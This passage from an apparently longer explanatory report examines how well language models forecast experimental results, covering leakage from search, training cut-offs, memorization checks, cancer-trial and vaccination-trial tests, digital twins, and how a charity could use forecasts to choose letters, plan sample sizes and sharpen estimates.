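El Lahib and colleagues then gave an OpenAI model different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions. The model's Brier score was 0.24 with no pages, 0.24 with pages that contained no later information, and 0.11 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it. Pages without later information didn't improve the score, so the entire improvement came from leakage.

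Filtering the search results with another model reduces the problem. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a second model found leaks in only 21 of the 1,377 search results that passed the filter, but a single page can be enough to settle a question. Search engines also use present knowledge to rank old pages. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Closed-book forecasts avoid these problems because they don't use search, but the model can still remember the result from its training.

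Finally, the question can contain a hint, especially if someone writes it after learning the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes couldn't have been confirmed until 2026. Questions written from news reports are often oddly specific, such as whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, and that detail suggests the event happened. If a question were about letter C's effect on gifts above $500 from retired men, a model might guess that the charity had found an effect there. Questions written from the study plan alone, like Vivalt's, avoid this problem.

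### What a training cut-off guarantees

A model tested only on studies released after its training cut-off can't have seen the papers themselves during training, provided the cut-off date is correct. Its training data may still include earlier talks or drafts that reported the results.

Published cut-off dates are only approximate. According to Paleka and colleagues, developers publish them to tell users how current a model's answers are, and some dates cover only the main phase of training, not material added later. The researchers tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023. When they asked for the date Presidents Biden and Xi had met that year, the model did not identify a meeting. When the prompt gave its cut-off as November, it gave the correct date, November 15. That answer may have been a guess, because the press had already been discussing a possible visit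 by October. Anthropic lists two dates for Claude Opus 4.6, three months apart, one for the model's reliable knowledge and one for its training data.

A model's release date is a safer limit, because developers rarely change a version after releasing it, though they can still add recent facts to the standing instructions the model receives with every question. But using the release date leaves fewer studies to test on.

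Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its cut-off can suggest how much it relies on memory, but the two sets of studies may differ in difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 had a hit rate of 74% for periods before its cut-off and 73% for later ones. The true difference could plausibly be from −5 to 9 points. The researchers didn't conclude that their test was free of leakage, because the periods differed in number of papers.

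Another option is to give the same questions to older and newer versions of a model, as *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* did. But newer versions tend to be better in other ways too, so an improvement may not come from memory.

GPT-4 predicted the results of Ashokkumar and colleagues' survey experiments well, even for those that weren't public by its training cut-off, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its accuracy. Studies that are still unpublished at the time of the test, such as Wen and colleagues' 33 machine-learning ideas, are even safer because the test doesn't depend on an exact cut-off. Researchers still have to check that nobody has described the results in a talk or on a web page.

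### Looking for signs of memory

The simplest check is to ask the model what it knows. *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked five models about ten papers published after January 1, 2026, and no model recognized any of them. But ten papers is a small sample. If a quarter of the papers in the test had leaked, a sample of ten would still miss all the leaked ones about 6% of the time.

Vivalt asked the models to report any results they recalled while forecasting. They reported none for the 39 papers that had passed the earlier screening, but reported some for papers Vivalt had already excluded. The check can therefore detect at least some remembered results, but not one that influences a forecast without the model being able to identify its source.

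Other checks test whether a model has memorized a text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem containing the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model completes "Jerica is" with the exact remaining words, the problem was very likely in its training data.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, used a more general measure. They built BrainBench, a test in which models choose between a real abstract and a copy with altered results. The models averaged 81% and human experts 63%. To check for memorization, the researchers calculated:

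ratio = zlib entropy / perplexity

Zlib entropy measures how hard a text is to compress with zlib, a standard compression program. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If a text is hard to compress but the model predicts it well, the ratio of zlib entropy to perplexity is high, and the model has probably memorized the text.

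Unlike the Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the web, the BrainBench abstracts showed no signs of memorization. But for models with known training data, the ratios for texts inside and outside that data overlapped heavily. Luo and colleagues suggest that models store scientific articles as general patterns instead of memorizing them. They may be right, but then the measure can't show whether a model has read a particular abstract. A model could also have learned the finding from a differently worded preprint.

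The low perplexity that raises this ratio can also have causes other than memorization. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may predict a time series unusually well just because the series is smooth. It describes new data from after the cut-off as a stronger safeguard.

Luo and colleagues had better evidence from two other checks. The models were no more accurate on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though preprints of the earlier ones were more likely to be in the training data. The researchers also trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts. The largest of these scored 72%, so a model that hasn't read the abstracts can achieve about 70% of the larger models' advantage over guessing.

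The models also did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so the wording of the altered sentences can't explain most of their accuracy. The models may still have found hints in the rest of the abstract, which the authors wrote after they knew the results.

Vivalt looked for signs of memorization in the forecast errors instead. If the models' lead over the baseline, the average of the other papers, came from a few leaked papers, removing the papers with the smallest errors should eliminate it. Vivalt removed up to half of the papers this way, and every model still beat the baseline. But papers with small effects tend to have small errors whether or not they leaked. A paper with large effects that the model predicted fairly well could remain in the sample and contribute much more to the model's lead. Removing the papers on which the model beat the baseline by the most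 would be a tougher test.

A model that copied the results would have a negative mean squared error after the correction for noise. GPT-6 Astra's is well above zero, so it can't have copied most of the results, though it could have remembered a few.

### An audit of cancer-trial forecasts

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Camilla Fezzi examined both leaked inputs and remembered results. Four models estimated the probability that a Phase 3 cancer trial, a large late-stage test of a treatment, would run to completion instead of stopping early. Completion doesn't mean the treatment worked. Poor efficacy or futility was the stated reason in only 16% of the stopped trials, while 28% had trouble recruiting patients.

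The main test covered 675 trials that began after 2015, 75% of which were completed. The models received each trial's design from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, but not its title or registry number. For comparison, Fezzi trained a decision-tree program on 1,691 older trials. The table gives the forecasts' Brier scores and their AUROC, which measures how well they separated completed trials from stopped ones (0.5 is no better than guessing). The last column covers 136 other trials whose outcomes entered the registry in or after December 2025.

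| Forecaster | AUROC, full record | Brier score, full record | AUROC, no enrollment | Brier score, no enrollment | AUROC, later trials, no enrollment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.101 | 0.899 | 0.113 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.129 | 0.844 | 0.142 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.828 | 0.150 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.223 | 0.716 | 0.258 | 0.574 |
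| Decision trees | 0.716 | 0.159 | 0.556 | 0.197 | 0.566 |
| Always 84%, the older trials' rate | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.500 |

Once a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the actual one, so the enrollment figure partly reflects how the trial went. The median was 296 patients for completed trials and 96 for stopped ones. Using the ratio of actual to planned enrollment as the only predictor gives an AUROC of 0.755, better than the decision trees achieved with the full record. The planned number alone is no better than guessing. Without the enrollment figure, the decision trees lost about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing. The language models lost much less, and Claude's skill against the constant forecast fell from 0.48 to 0.41.

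The models may have needed the figure less because they had memorized the trials. Fezzi gave them each trial's design without the title, registry number or enrollment and asked them to identify it. Nobody could guess the eight-digit registry number from the design, but Claude gave it exactly for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. Asking the models whether they recognized a trial was uninformative, because every model answered yes for at least 89% of them.

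The models also remembered many outcomes. The outcomes they recalled had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.82 when scored as forecasts. The models did almost as well when Fezzi gave them only the registry number and title as when they had the whole design except enrollment. They may not have relied entirely on memory, because a title often names the drug and the disease, and a model may know how trials of similar drugs usually go. Claude's AUROC was still 0.82 on the 178 trials that no model could identify by number, though it may have remembered some of these trials without knowing their numbers.

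Sorting the trials by when their results were posted would not have revealed the problem. Without enrollment, Claude's AUROC was 0.915 for trials with results posted by 2022 and 0.886 for those posted from 2025 on. Between the same two groups, the AUROC of the decision trees, which used the full record and could not have memorized the results, fell from 0.789 to 0.550. A researcher might conclude that the newer trials were harder and that Claude predicted them well without relying on memory.

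Even the newest trials had finished collecting their main data by mid-December 2025, months before Claude's cut-off in June 2026, and Claude could give the registry numbers of 66% of them. The decision trees did worse because the stopped trials in the newest group had run longer and enrolled more patients, so a low enrollment figure no longer revealed that a trial had been stopped. Splitting trials by date tests for memory only if the outcomes became known after the cut-off, regardless of when the results were published.

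The 136 later trials come closer to such a test. The models received each trial's last registry entry from before the outcome, without enrollment. Compared with the main test, Claude lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and GPT-5.5 lost more than half. Gemini and DeepSeek were no longer clearly better than guessing. Some of the outcomes may still have leaked, because 27 of the trials had finished collecting their main data before 2024 and the registry was slow to record that they had ended.

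The drop could come from lost memory or from harder trials. To separate the two, Fezzi compared models with different cut-offs. If memory explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, the lead should be largest on the 93 trials that became final from December 2025 through June 2026, which Claude could have seen but GPT-5.5, with a cut-off of December 1, 2025, could not. On those trials, Claude's AUROC was only 0.01 higher. On the 43 trials from July on, which neither model could have seen, it was 0.24 higher. This suggests that Claude's lead doesn't come from memory, but only nine of those 43 trials stopped early, so luck may explain part of the difference. The comparison also doesn't show how much either model's accuracy in the main test depended on memory.

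### When a model has read the result but doesn't reproduce it

Finding a study in the training data doesn't prove that the model remembers it. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for two trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. They found 16 of 36 passages from the paper on the Swedish trial, but nothing from the paper on the Ghanaian one.

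Among the Swedish participants used for the test, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The smaller version of OLMo 2 predicted that about 2% of participants would get vaccinated in every group, so it predicted that the payment would have no effect. But the model was answering for individual participants, and it might have done better if asked directly what the trial found.

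GPT-4o predicted an effect of 4.2 points, which is closer to the published paper's estimate than to the 4.7 points found among the participants used to test it. We would expect this if GPT-4o remembered the published result. But the published estimate and the 4.7 points are too close together for one match to be strong evidence, and outsiders can't search GPT-4o's training data for the paper.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* cites evidence that models memorize steadily more knowledge as they get larger. A small model's failure to reproduce a study in its training data is therefore only weak evidence that a much larger model would fail too.

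### Forecasts made before the result exists

The gold standard, according to Paleka and colleagues, is to collect forecasts for open questions and wait for the answers. If the charity saves a dated copy of a model's forecasts before it mails the letters, the model can't have read the final results, whatever its cut-off, though it could still have seen results from a pilot.

Locking the forecasts before data collection is safer than locking them just before publication. In the second case, the charity would already know the results when writing the questions, and might leave out a letter that had done badly. It should also decide in advance which forecasts it will score, so that it can't drop the inaccurate ones later.

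The main drawback is the wait for results. By the time a three-year trial of a guaranteed income ended, developers would have long since replaced the model being tested. Each question can also be used only once, because later models may have read the answer. Machine-learning researchers can avoid most of the delay by running new experiments for the test, as Bansal and colleagues did. The charity would only need to wait for the donations to arrive.

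## Why accuracy across many studies may not hold for one trial

Suppose a model forecasts two studies, one of tutoring programs and one of fundraising letters, with effects in standard deviations.

| Treatment | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring program 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Tutoring program 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Letter 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Letter 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The correlation between predicted and actual effects across all four treatments is 0.99, yet the model ranked the treatments in the wrong order within each study. The model correctly predicted that tutoring has larger effects than letters, but that doesn't help a charity choose between two letters.

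The top line of the correlation formula splits into a part between studies and a part within them:

Σ(f − f̄)(y − ȳ) = Σ(f̄ₛ − f̄)(ȳₛ − ȳ) + Σ(f − f̄ₛ)(y − ȳₛ)

Here f̄ₛ and ȳₛ are the average forecast and average result in the treatment's own study. In this example the sum is 0.0784 − 0.0004 = 0.0780, so getting both orders wrong lowers the sum by only about half a percent.

A model can also order both pairs correctly and still have a negative pooled correlation. If the model had forecast 0.10 and 0.12 for the tutoring programs and 0.20 and 0.22 for the letters, it would have done this, with a pooled correlation of −0.96.

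To measure accuracy within studies, researchers can subtract each study's average forecast and average result from its individual forecasts and results before computing the correlation, or count how many pairs of treatments from the same study the model orders correctly. A separate correlation for each study is uninformative when there are few treatments, because with only two it is always 1 or −1. The correlation of 0.85 for GPT-4's simulated survey experiments was computed across studies on many subjects. Correlations were lower for megastudies, where all the interventions target the same outcome.

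### Two vaccination trials

An experimenter planning one trial needs to know whether a model can predict how that trial's treatments will affect its population. Batistoni and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, using two completed trials that measured COVID-19 vaccination from official records.

The Swedish trial had 8,286 participants aged 18 to 49. Some could earn 200 kronor (about $24) by getting vaccinated. Others took an information quiz, did a task about arguments for vaccination, read a prompt about its social impact, or received no reminders. The Ghanaian trial had 3,075 participants in 234 villages. Participants in each village watched one of four 45-second videos: a placebo, a health message, an offer of about $3 for getting vaccinated within six weeks, or the same offer with about $10.

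The researchers set aside a random 20% of each trial as a pilot and used 60% to test the forecasts. In the Swedish test sample, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, and the other treatments changed it by between −2.1 and 0.8 points. In Ghana, the smaller payment raised it by 13.3 points and the larger one by 11.2, while the health message lowered it by 3.2. Only the effects of the Swedish payment and the smaller Ghanaian payment were statistically distinguishable from zero.

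The researchers used five models to simulate the participants. Each prompt described the setting, one person and that person's treatment, and the model estimated the probability that the person would get vaccinated. The researchers tested GPT-4o only as released. They tested the other four models, a smaller and a larger version of both OLMo 2 and Qwen3, as released and after fine-tuning in three ways: on 87,680 records from other vaccination experiments and surveys, on the pilot data, and on the records followed by the pilot data. The table shows the root mean squared error of the predicted effects, in percentage points. Ranges run from the best to the worst of these four models.

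| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-weight models as released | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
| GPT-4o as released | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Trained on other studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Trained on other studies, then the pilot | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates, no model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect, no model | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that noise alone can produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

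Without the pilot, the models were unreliable. Their predictions of vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points, and the four models trained on other studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points for the Swedish payment. For three of these models, the wording of the treatment accounted for 61–72% of the variation in predictions, compared with 0.2% of the variation in what people did. The models could hardly have learned from their training records that cash works. Only two of the cash incentives in those records had data on actual vaccinations. One had raised vaccination by one point, and a labeling error made the other appear to lower it by 14.

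Training the models on the pilot brought most of their predicted vaccination rates within sampling error of the real ones. But the pilot's own rates, used directly as forecasts, were about as accurate. The predicted effects also followed the pilot's, including their noise. In the Swedish pilot, the vaccination rate was 1.6 percentage points higher with the payment than without it. The models trained on that pilot predicted effects of 1.6 to 2.8 points, while the effect in the test sample was 4.7 points.

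The Ghanaian pilot had only ten or eleven villages per group, and by chance its results suggested that the larger payment lowered vaccination by 6.9 points and the smaller one raised it by 22.4. The models stored most of this as facts about named villages, which accounted for 96–99% of the variation in their predictions. Little of it carried over to other villages, where the models predicted that the smaller payment would add only 1.8 to 6.6 points. Predicting smaller effects made the forecasts more accurate than the pilot's own estimates in most cases, because the pilot was so noisy that even a prediction of no effect was more accurate.

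The models trained on a pilot had errors indistinguishable from those of simply predicting no effect. Batistoni and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with simple regressions fitted to the same training data. In 72 comparisons, the language model was more accurate once and less accurate 26 times, and the other 45 showed no clear difference.

Some models did predict fairly well whether individual Swedes would get vaccinated. After training on the pilot, they had a skill of 0.15 to 0.17 relative to predicting the group's vaccination rate for everyone in it. A regression using four questions on attitudes to vaccines did about as well. This doesn't show that the models could predict the treatments' effects, because missing the payment's effect entirely adds only about 0.002 (0.047²) to the expected Brier score.

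The five models are all well behind the best of 2026, and they simulated participants instead of forecasting the effects directly. A stronger model might have done better, but the improvement would have been hard to detect in these two trials.

### How little one trial can show about a forecaster

Suppose letter A's true effect is $1 and the trial's standard error is also $1. One forecaster predicts $1, and another, who knows nothing about letters, predicts no effect. The correct forecast will be closer to the measured effect if that effect is above 50 cents, which happens 69% of the time. In the other 31% of trials, the uninformed forecaster will look more accurate.

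More effects help if their chance errors are independent. Suppose one forecaster knows k true effects exactly and another is off by the same amount d on each. Then:

chance that the perfect forecaster has the lower squared error = Φ(√k × d / (2 × SE))

A forecaster who predicts every true effect exactly needs 11 effects for a 95% chance of scoring better than a rival whose predictions are each off by one standard error. If the rival is off by half a standard error, the forecaster needs 44.

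Testing more letters in the same trial helps only up to a point, because the charity compares all of them with the same control group. If the control group happens to give unusually generously, every letter looks less effective. Suppose every letter truly adds $1, the rival predicts no effect for any of them, and all groups are the same size. The perfect forecaster's chance of beating the rival stays below 76%, however many letters the charity tests.

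Trials that assign whole villages also provide less information per person, because neighbors tend to make the same choice. In Ghana, the correlation between the choices of two people in the same village was 0.65. By the standard formula for such trials, data from the 1,350 people used to measure the effects provided about as much information as data from 200 people in separate villages would have.

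This makes it hard to interpret the one model that seemed to succeed in Ghana. The larger version of Qwen3, trained on other studies, predicted effects of 13.5 and 11.3 points for the two payments, almost exactly matching the measured effects. Its training data may have included the published results, since Qwen3's developers trained it after the paper came out. Luck must also have played a part, because when the researchers added another fifth of the trial to the test sample, the measured effect of the larger payment fell from 11 points to about zero. The same forecast would then have been far too high.

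A fair test of a forecaster therefore usually needs either a very large trial or many trials. Using many trials reduces the noise, but it measures average accuracy, and a model that is accurate on average may still get the next trial badly wrong.

### Predicting particular people

A charity may want to know how a particular donor will respond, perhaps to decide which letter to send them. A "digital twin" is a model given detailed information about a real person so that it can answer as that person would.

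Two early tests were encouraging. One used twins of more than 1,000 people, built from two-hour interviews, and the other used twins of more than 2,000 people, built from their answers to over 500 questions. People don't always give the same answer twice, so in both tests researchers divided the twins' accuracy by people's accuracy in reproducing their own earlier answers. The result was 85% in the first test and 88% in the second.

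In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the second test back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They gave GPT-4.1 different amounts of information about each person and compared its answers with the person's own. Accuracy is one minus the average gap between the two answers, as a share of the scale. The correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, then averaged across outcomes.

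| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of extra answers made the twins slightly better at telling people apart but no more accurate overall. This is possible because the twins' predictions can rank two people correctly and still miss both scores. If two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale, predicting 3 for both is off by one point each time. Predicting 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it puts the people in the right order.

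The interview study reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person, which has the same weakness as pooling unlike studies. Nearly everyone agrees more with "I love my family" than with "I enjoy paying bills", so a twin's answers can correlate highly with a person's across questions even if they reflect nothing specific to that person. To choose which donors should get letter B, the charity needs the correlation across people.

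Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. The answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They relied heavily on demographic stereotypes, much like those of the simulated survey respondents that Smith and colleagues studied at the Pew Research Center. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Compared with the real participants' answers, they were skewed toward trust in other people and acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and they showed too much knowledge and rationality.

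The last distortion matters for experiments on common errors of judgment, and the model's memory of its training data can hide it. For example, people tend to stick with whatever option is preselected. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. In the well-known experiment, they may have been repeating what the model had read.

The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, more than three times letter B's effect. Some of that error would cancel in a comparison of two letters, because a twin that rates one letter too high may also rate the other too high. The researchers also tried other models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any setup was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 set to give less random answers.

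### Which studies the evidence covers

Most of the evidence on simulated participants comes from American survey experiments, in which people read a text and report an attitude or intention. These experiments suit a language model well because the treatment is text and the training data contain a lot of American opinion. The 36 economics papers in Vivalt's test of direct forecasts are more varied, but the sample leaves out trials with sparse registrations.

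Accuracy seems to be lower, or at least less predictable, outside this range. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 was less accurate for studies of gender and for non-Western settings in one test on published field experiments. In the vaccination trials, GPT-4o predicted that both payments tested in Ghana would reduce vaccination, and its predicted vaccination rates were off by 47 to 72 percentage points there, compared with 10 to 16 in Sweden. The difference in accuracy may not be due to the country, because the two trials also differed in design and treatments.

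The climate experiment in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* gives a broader comparison, across 62 countries. Three small models predicted individual answers almost as well as regressions fitted to human data, but their predicted treatment effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, twice as much as the regressions'. Differences between countries accounted for at most 1.6% of the variation in the models' errors for individual answers, but 12–16% for effects. A model that simulates realistic answers everywhere may therefore predict effects much better in some countries than in others.

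The errors were larger for people's actions than for their beliefs or support for policies. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among the human participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini, so the model's predictions may rest on the assumption that people who are persuaded will act. Oddly, the predicted effect on action rose by 3.5 points when the researchers removed the persuasive force from a text about the scientific consensus.

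Linking belief to action doesn't always make the predictions less accurate, though. When the researchers had the models reason from a theory in which values and beliefs lead to action, the correlation in GPT-4o-mini's simulations rose to 0.75, even further from the human figure. Yet this prompt produced the most accurate predictions of the effects of any they tried, with errors of 5.4 to 5.8 points.

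Fundraising letters are text, and an American charity's donors are probably well represented in the training data. But the trial measures how much money people send, and a model that predicts well how people say they would respond to a letter may still be wrong about that.

### Ranking many candidates

These concerns may matter less to a funder, which often needs to find the more promising ideas on a long list rather than predict any single trial precisely. If the list is as varied as the studies behind a pooled correlation, that correlation is the right one to use. Suppose a funder has 100 programs whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10 SD, and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with those effects. If both follow bell curves, the true effects of the ten programs with the highest forecasts will be about 0.10 SD larger on average than those of ten random programs, even though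 many individual forecasts will be wrong.

The reply is weaker when the ideas being compared are similar. The true effects of the charity's four letters have a standard deviation of about $1. If the forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the true effects, picking the letter with the highest forecast would gain about 88 cents per recipient over picking one at random. If the correlation among similar letters is only 0.2, the gain is about 21 cents, and a charity relying on the pooled correlation of 0.85 would have expected about four times as much.

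*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses proposals to use simulations only for relative judgments, such as finding the best intervention, because the predicted effects are too large. It cautions that a ranking is less precise than it looks, since two adjacent letters are one rank apart whether their forecasts differ by 20 cents or by $2. If each forecast has an independent error of about $1, the letter with the higher forecast is actually better about 56% of the time when the gap is 20 cents and 92% of the time when it is $2.

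The charity could treat letters with similar forecasts as tied, but to set the cutoff it needs to know the model's typical error for letters like its own. *This human study did not involve human subjects* concludes that finding the typical error in a given field takes trial and error against human data. The charity would need to have the model forecast letters that the charity has already tested but never published, and check how often the model puts letters from the same mailing in the right order.

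## What a forecast is worth to an experimenter

Once the charity knows how accurate a model is on letters like its own, it can calculate the forecasts' value in dollars or in people, which depends on how it uses them. To choose a letter, it needs forecasts that rank the letters correctly. To plan a trial, it needs accurate forecasts of the effect's size. To make a trial's estimate more precise, it needs forecasts of how people will differ from one another, which don't require any information about the letters.

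### Choosing what to test

Suppose the charity has ten new letters and will send the one with the highest forecast. Across the letters, the true effects have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r with the forecasts. If both follow bell curves, a letter whose forecast is z standard deviations above average has an expected true effect of:

average effect + r × s × z

The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The letter with the highest forecast therefore has an expected effect of r × 1.54 × s above average, while the truly best letter is 1.54 × s above average. Dividing one by the other gives:

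expected gain from the top forecast / expected gain from the best letter = r

With r = 0.7, the top-ranked letter is about 1.08 standard deviations above average. The rule holds for any number of candidates.

The table applies the rule to ten letters whose true effects have a standard deviation of $1. The last column gives the number of people who would have to receive each letter in a trial for the charity to choose equally well by picking the letter with the highest average gift.

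| Correlation with true effects | Gain over a random letter | Chance that the best letter is in the top five forecasts | People per letter in an equally good trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.31 | 63% | 17 |
| 0.5 | $0.77 | 80% | 133 |
| 0.7 | $1.08 | 90% | 384 |
| 1 | $1.54 | 100% | no finite number |

At a correlation of 0.7, the forecasts are as informative as a pilot mailing to 3,840 people, and the charity could drop half of the candidate letters with only a 10% risk of dropping the best one. At a correlation of 0.2, they are only as informative as a very small pilot.

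Bansal and colleagues apply the same rule to their machine-learning ideas. They calculate that the idea Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first would deliver about 70% of the best idea's gain, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Astra's first choice and 36% for Kimi K3's. These figures pool eight tasks, and on single tasks Astra's share would range from 14% to 90%. The rule measures gains relative to the average idea, which may itself be worse than making no change.

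A model that proposes experiments has to choose among its own ideas. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six frontier models read seven recent papers on language processing, propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. A separate program then attempted all 415 experiments, and three other models judged the results. The proposers' top-ranked experiments matched the judges' favorite more often than random picks would. But Kanke couldn't show that they did better than the experiments the proposers had written first.

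The evidence is more favorable when models can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and human experts eight research tasks, with up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip per attempt. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, and the leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

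Better forecasts probably explain only part of this progress. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of the experiments, given the earlier results from the same attempt. They divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. On this scale, repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and a perfect forecaster would still have an error of at least 0.211 because of noise. Models have closed about half of that gap, but their error has been falling by only about 0.05 a year. The rapid gains in efficiency may come more from the ideas the models propose and how they build on results.

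TasteVal's tasks also suit this way of working, because scoring is quick and has little noise. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. A charity that sends one mailing a year and gets noisy results would benefit much less from a model's ability to learn from them.

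### Deciding how many people to recruit

For 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result), the true effect has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. With two equal groups, this requires:

people per group = 2 × 2.80² × SD² / effect²

Suppose a model forecasts that letter B will add $4, but the true effect is $2. If the standard deviation is $20, the charity would plan for 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 16 = 392 people per group. It needs 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 4 = 1,568, four times as many.

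With 392 people per group, the standard error is $1.43, so the true effect is only 1.40 standard errors from zero. The study's actual power is:

1 − Φ(1.96 − 1.40) = 1 − Φ(0.56) = 0.29

The charity would miss a real effect 71% of the time. A significant result would overstate the effect, because the measured effect has to be at least $2.80 to reach significance. The average significant result would be about $3.70, which would seem to confirm the inflated forecast.

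Simulated participants often exaggerate effects about twofold, partly because their answers vary too little, so halving the forecast is a sensible correction. But a forecast that is right on average can still lead to a study that is too small. If letter B's true effect is equally likely to be $1 or $3, a study planned for $2 has 29% power in the first case and 99% in the second, an average of 64%. The charity should therefore ask for a range for the true effect and average the power over it.

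It could also plan for the smallest effect that would make it switch letters. If that effect is $1, it needs 6,272 people per group, whatever the model predicts. The forecast would then help it decide only whether such a large trial is worth running.

*This human study did not involve human subjects*, by Jessica Hullman and colleagues, suggests also using a model at this stage to generate made-up datasets from a description of the study, including some that violate the researchers' assumptions. The charity could run its planned analysis on these datasets before mailing anything, to see whether a few very large gifts would distort the result.

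### Sharpening an estimate with predictions

Suppose the charity also wants to know how letter B affects people's trust in it, on a scale from 0 to 10. It can afford to phone only 100 of the 800 people in each group. Prediction-powered inference combines those calls with a model's predictions for everyone else:

1. The model predicts the answer of each person in the letter B group from that person's giving history and the letter.
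2. The charity phones 100 people chosen at random. Their answers average 6.1 and the model's predictions for them average 6.8, so the predictions are 0.7 too high.
3. The predictions for the other 700 people average 7.0. Subtracting the measured error gives an estimate of 6.3.
4. The charity does the same for the group that got the usual letter and takes the difference between the two estimates.

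The calls alone would have given 6.1 for letter B. The estimate is higher because the model expected slightly less trust from the people phoned than from the rest, which suggests that the charity happened to reach a less trusting group. The general formula makes this adjustment explicit:

estimate = average answer + λ × (average prediction for the rest − average prediction for those phoned)

In this example, λ is 1. Because the charity phones people at random, the difference in parentheses averages zero over repeated samples, so even terrible predictions don't bias the estimate, though they can make it noisier. A smaller λ gives the predictions less weight, and at 0 the estimate uses only the calls.

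Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how much the predictions help. With n people phoned, N others and the best choice of λ:

effective sample = n / [1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)]

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers across people who got the same letter. If it is 0.4, the 100 calls give as precise an estimate as 116 calls would without the predictions, and if it is 0.7, as precise as 175. When N is much larger than n, the number of calls needed falls by a fraction of roughly ρ², or 16% for a correlation of 0.4. A model could reach that correlation by predicting which donors are trusting, even if it predicted that both letters would work equally well.

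The guarantee depends on the model not having learned from the people used to correct it. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the extreme case in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*. If a model exactly reproduces the answers it was trained on, its measured error on those people is zero, and nothing corrects its errors on everyone else. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the resulting confidence intervals would also be too narrow. Researchers can still train on the human sample if they divide it into parts and measure the error on each part with a model trained only on the other parts.

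### How much precision the predictions have added

In the Swedish vaccination trial, Batistoni and colleagues used the real outcomes of 1,657 people and treated those of another 4,972 as unknown. The predictions increased the effective sample by up to 15%, which is equivalent to adding about 250 participants but narrows the confidence interval by only about 7%. The models trained on the trial's pilot gave the best results, even though those models hadn't recovered the treatment effects.

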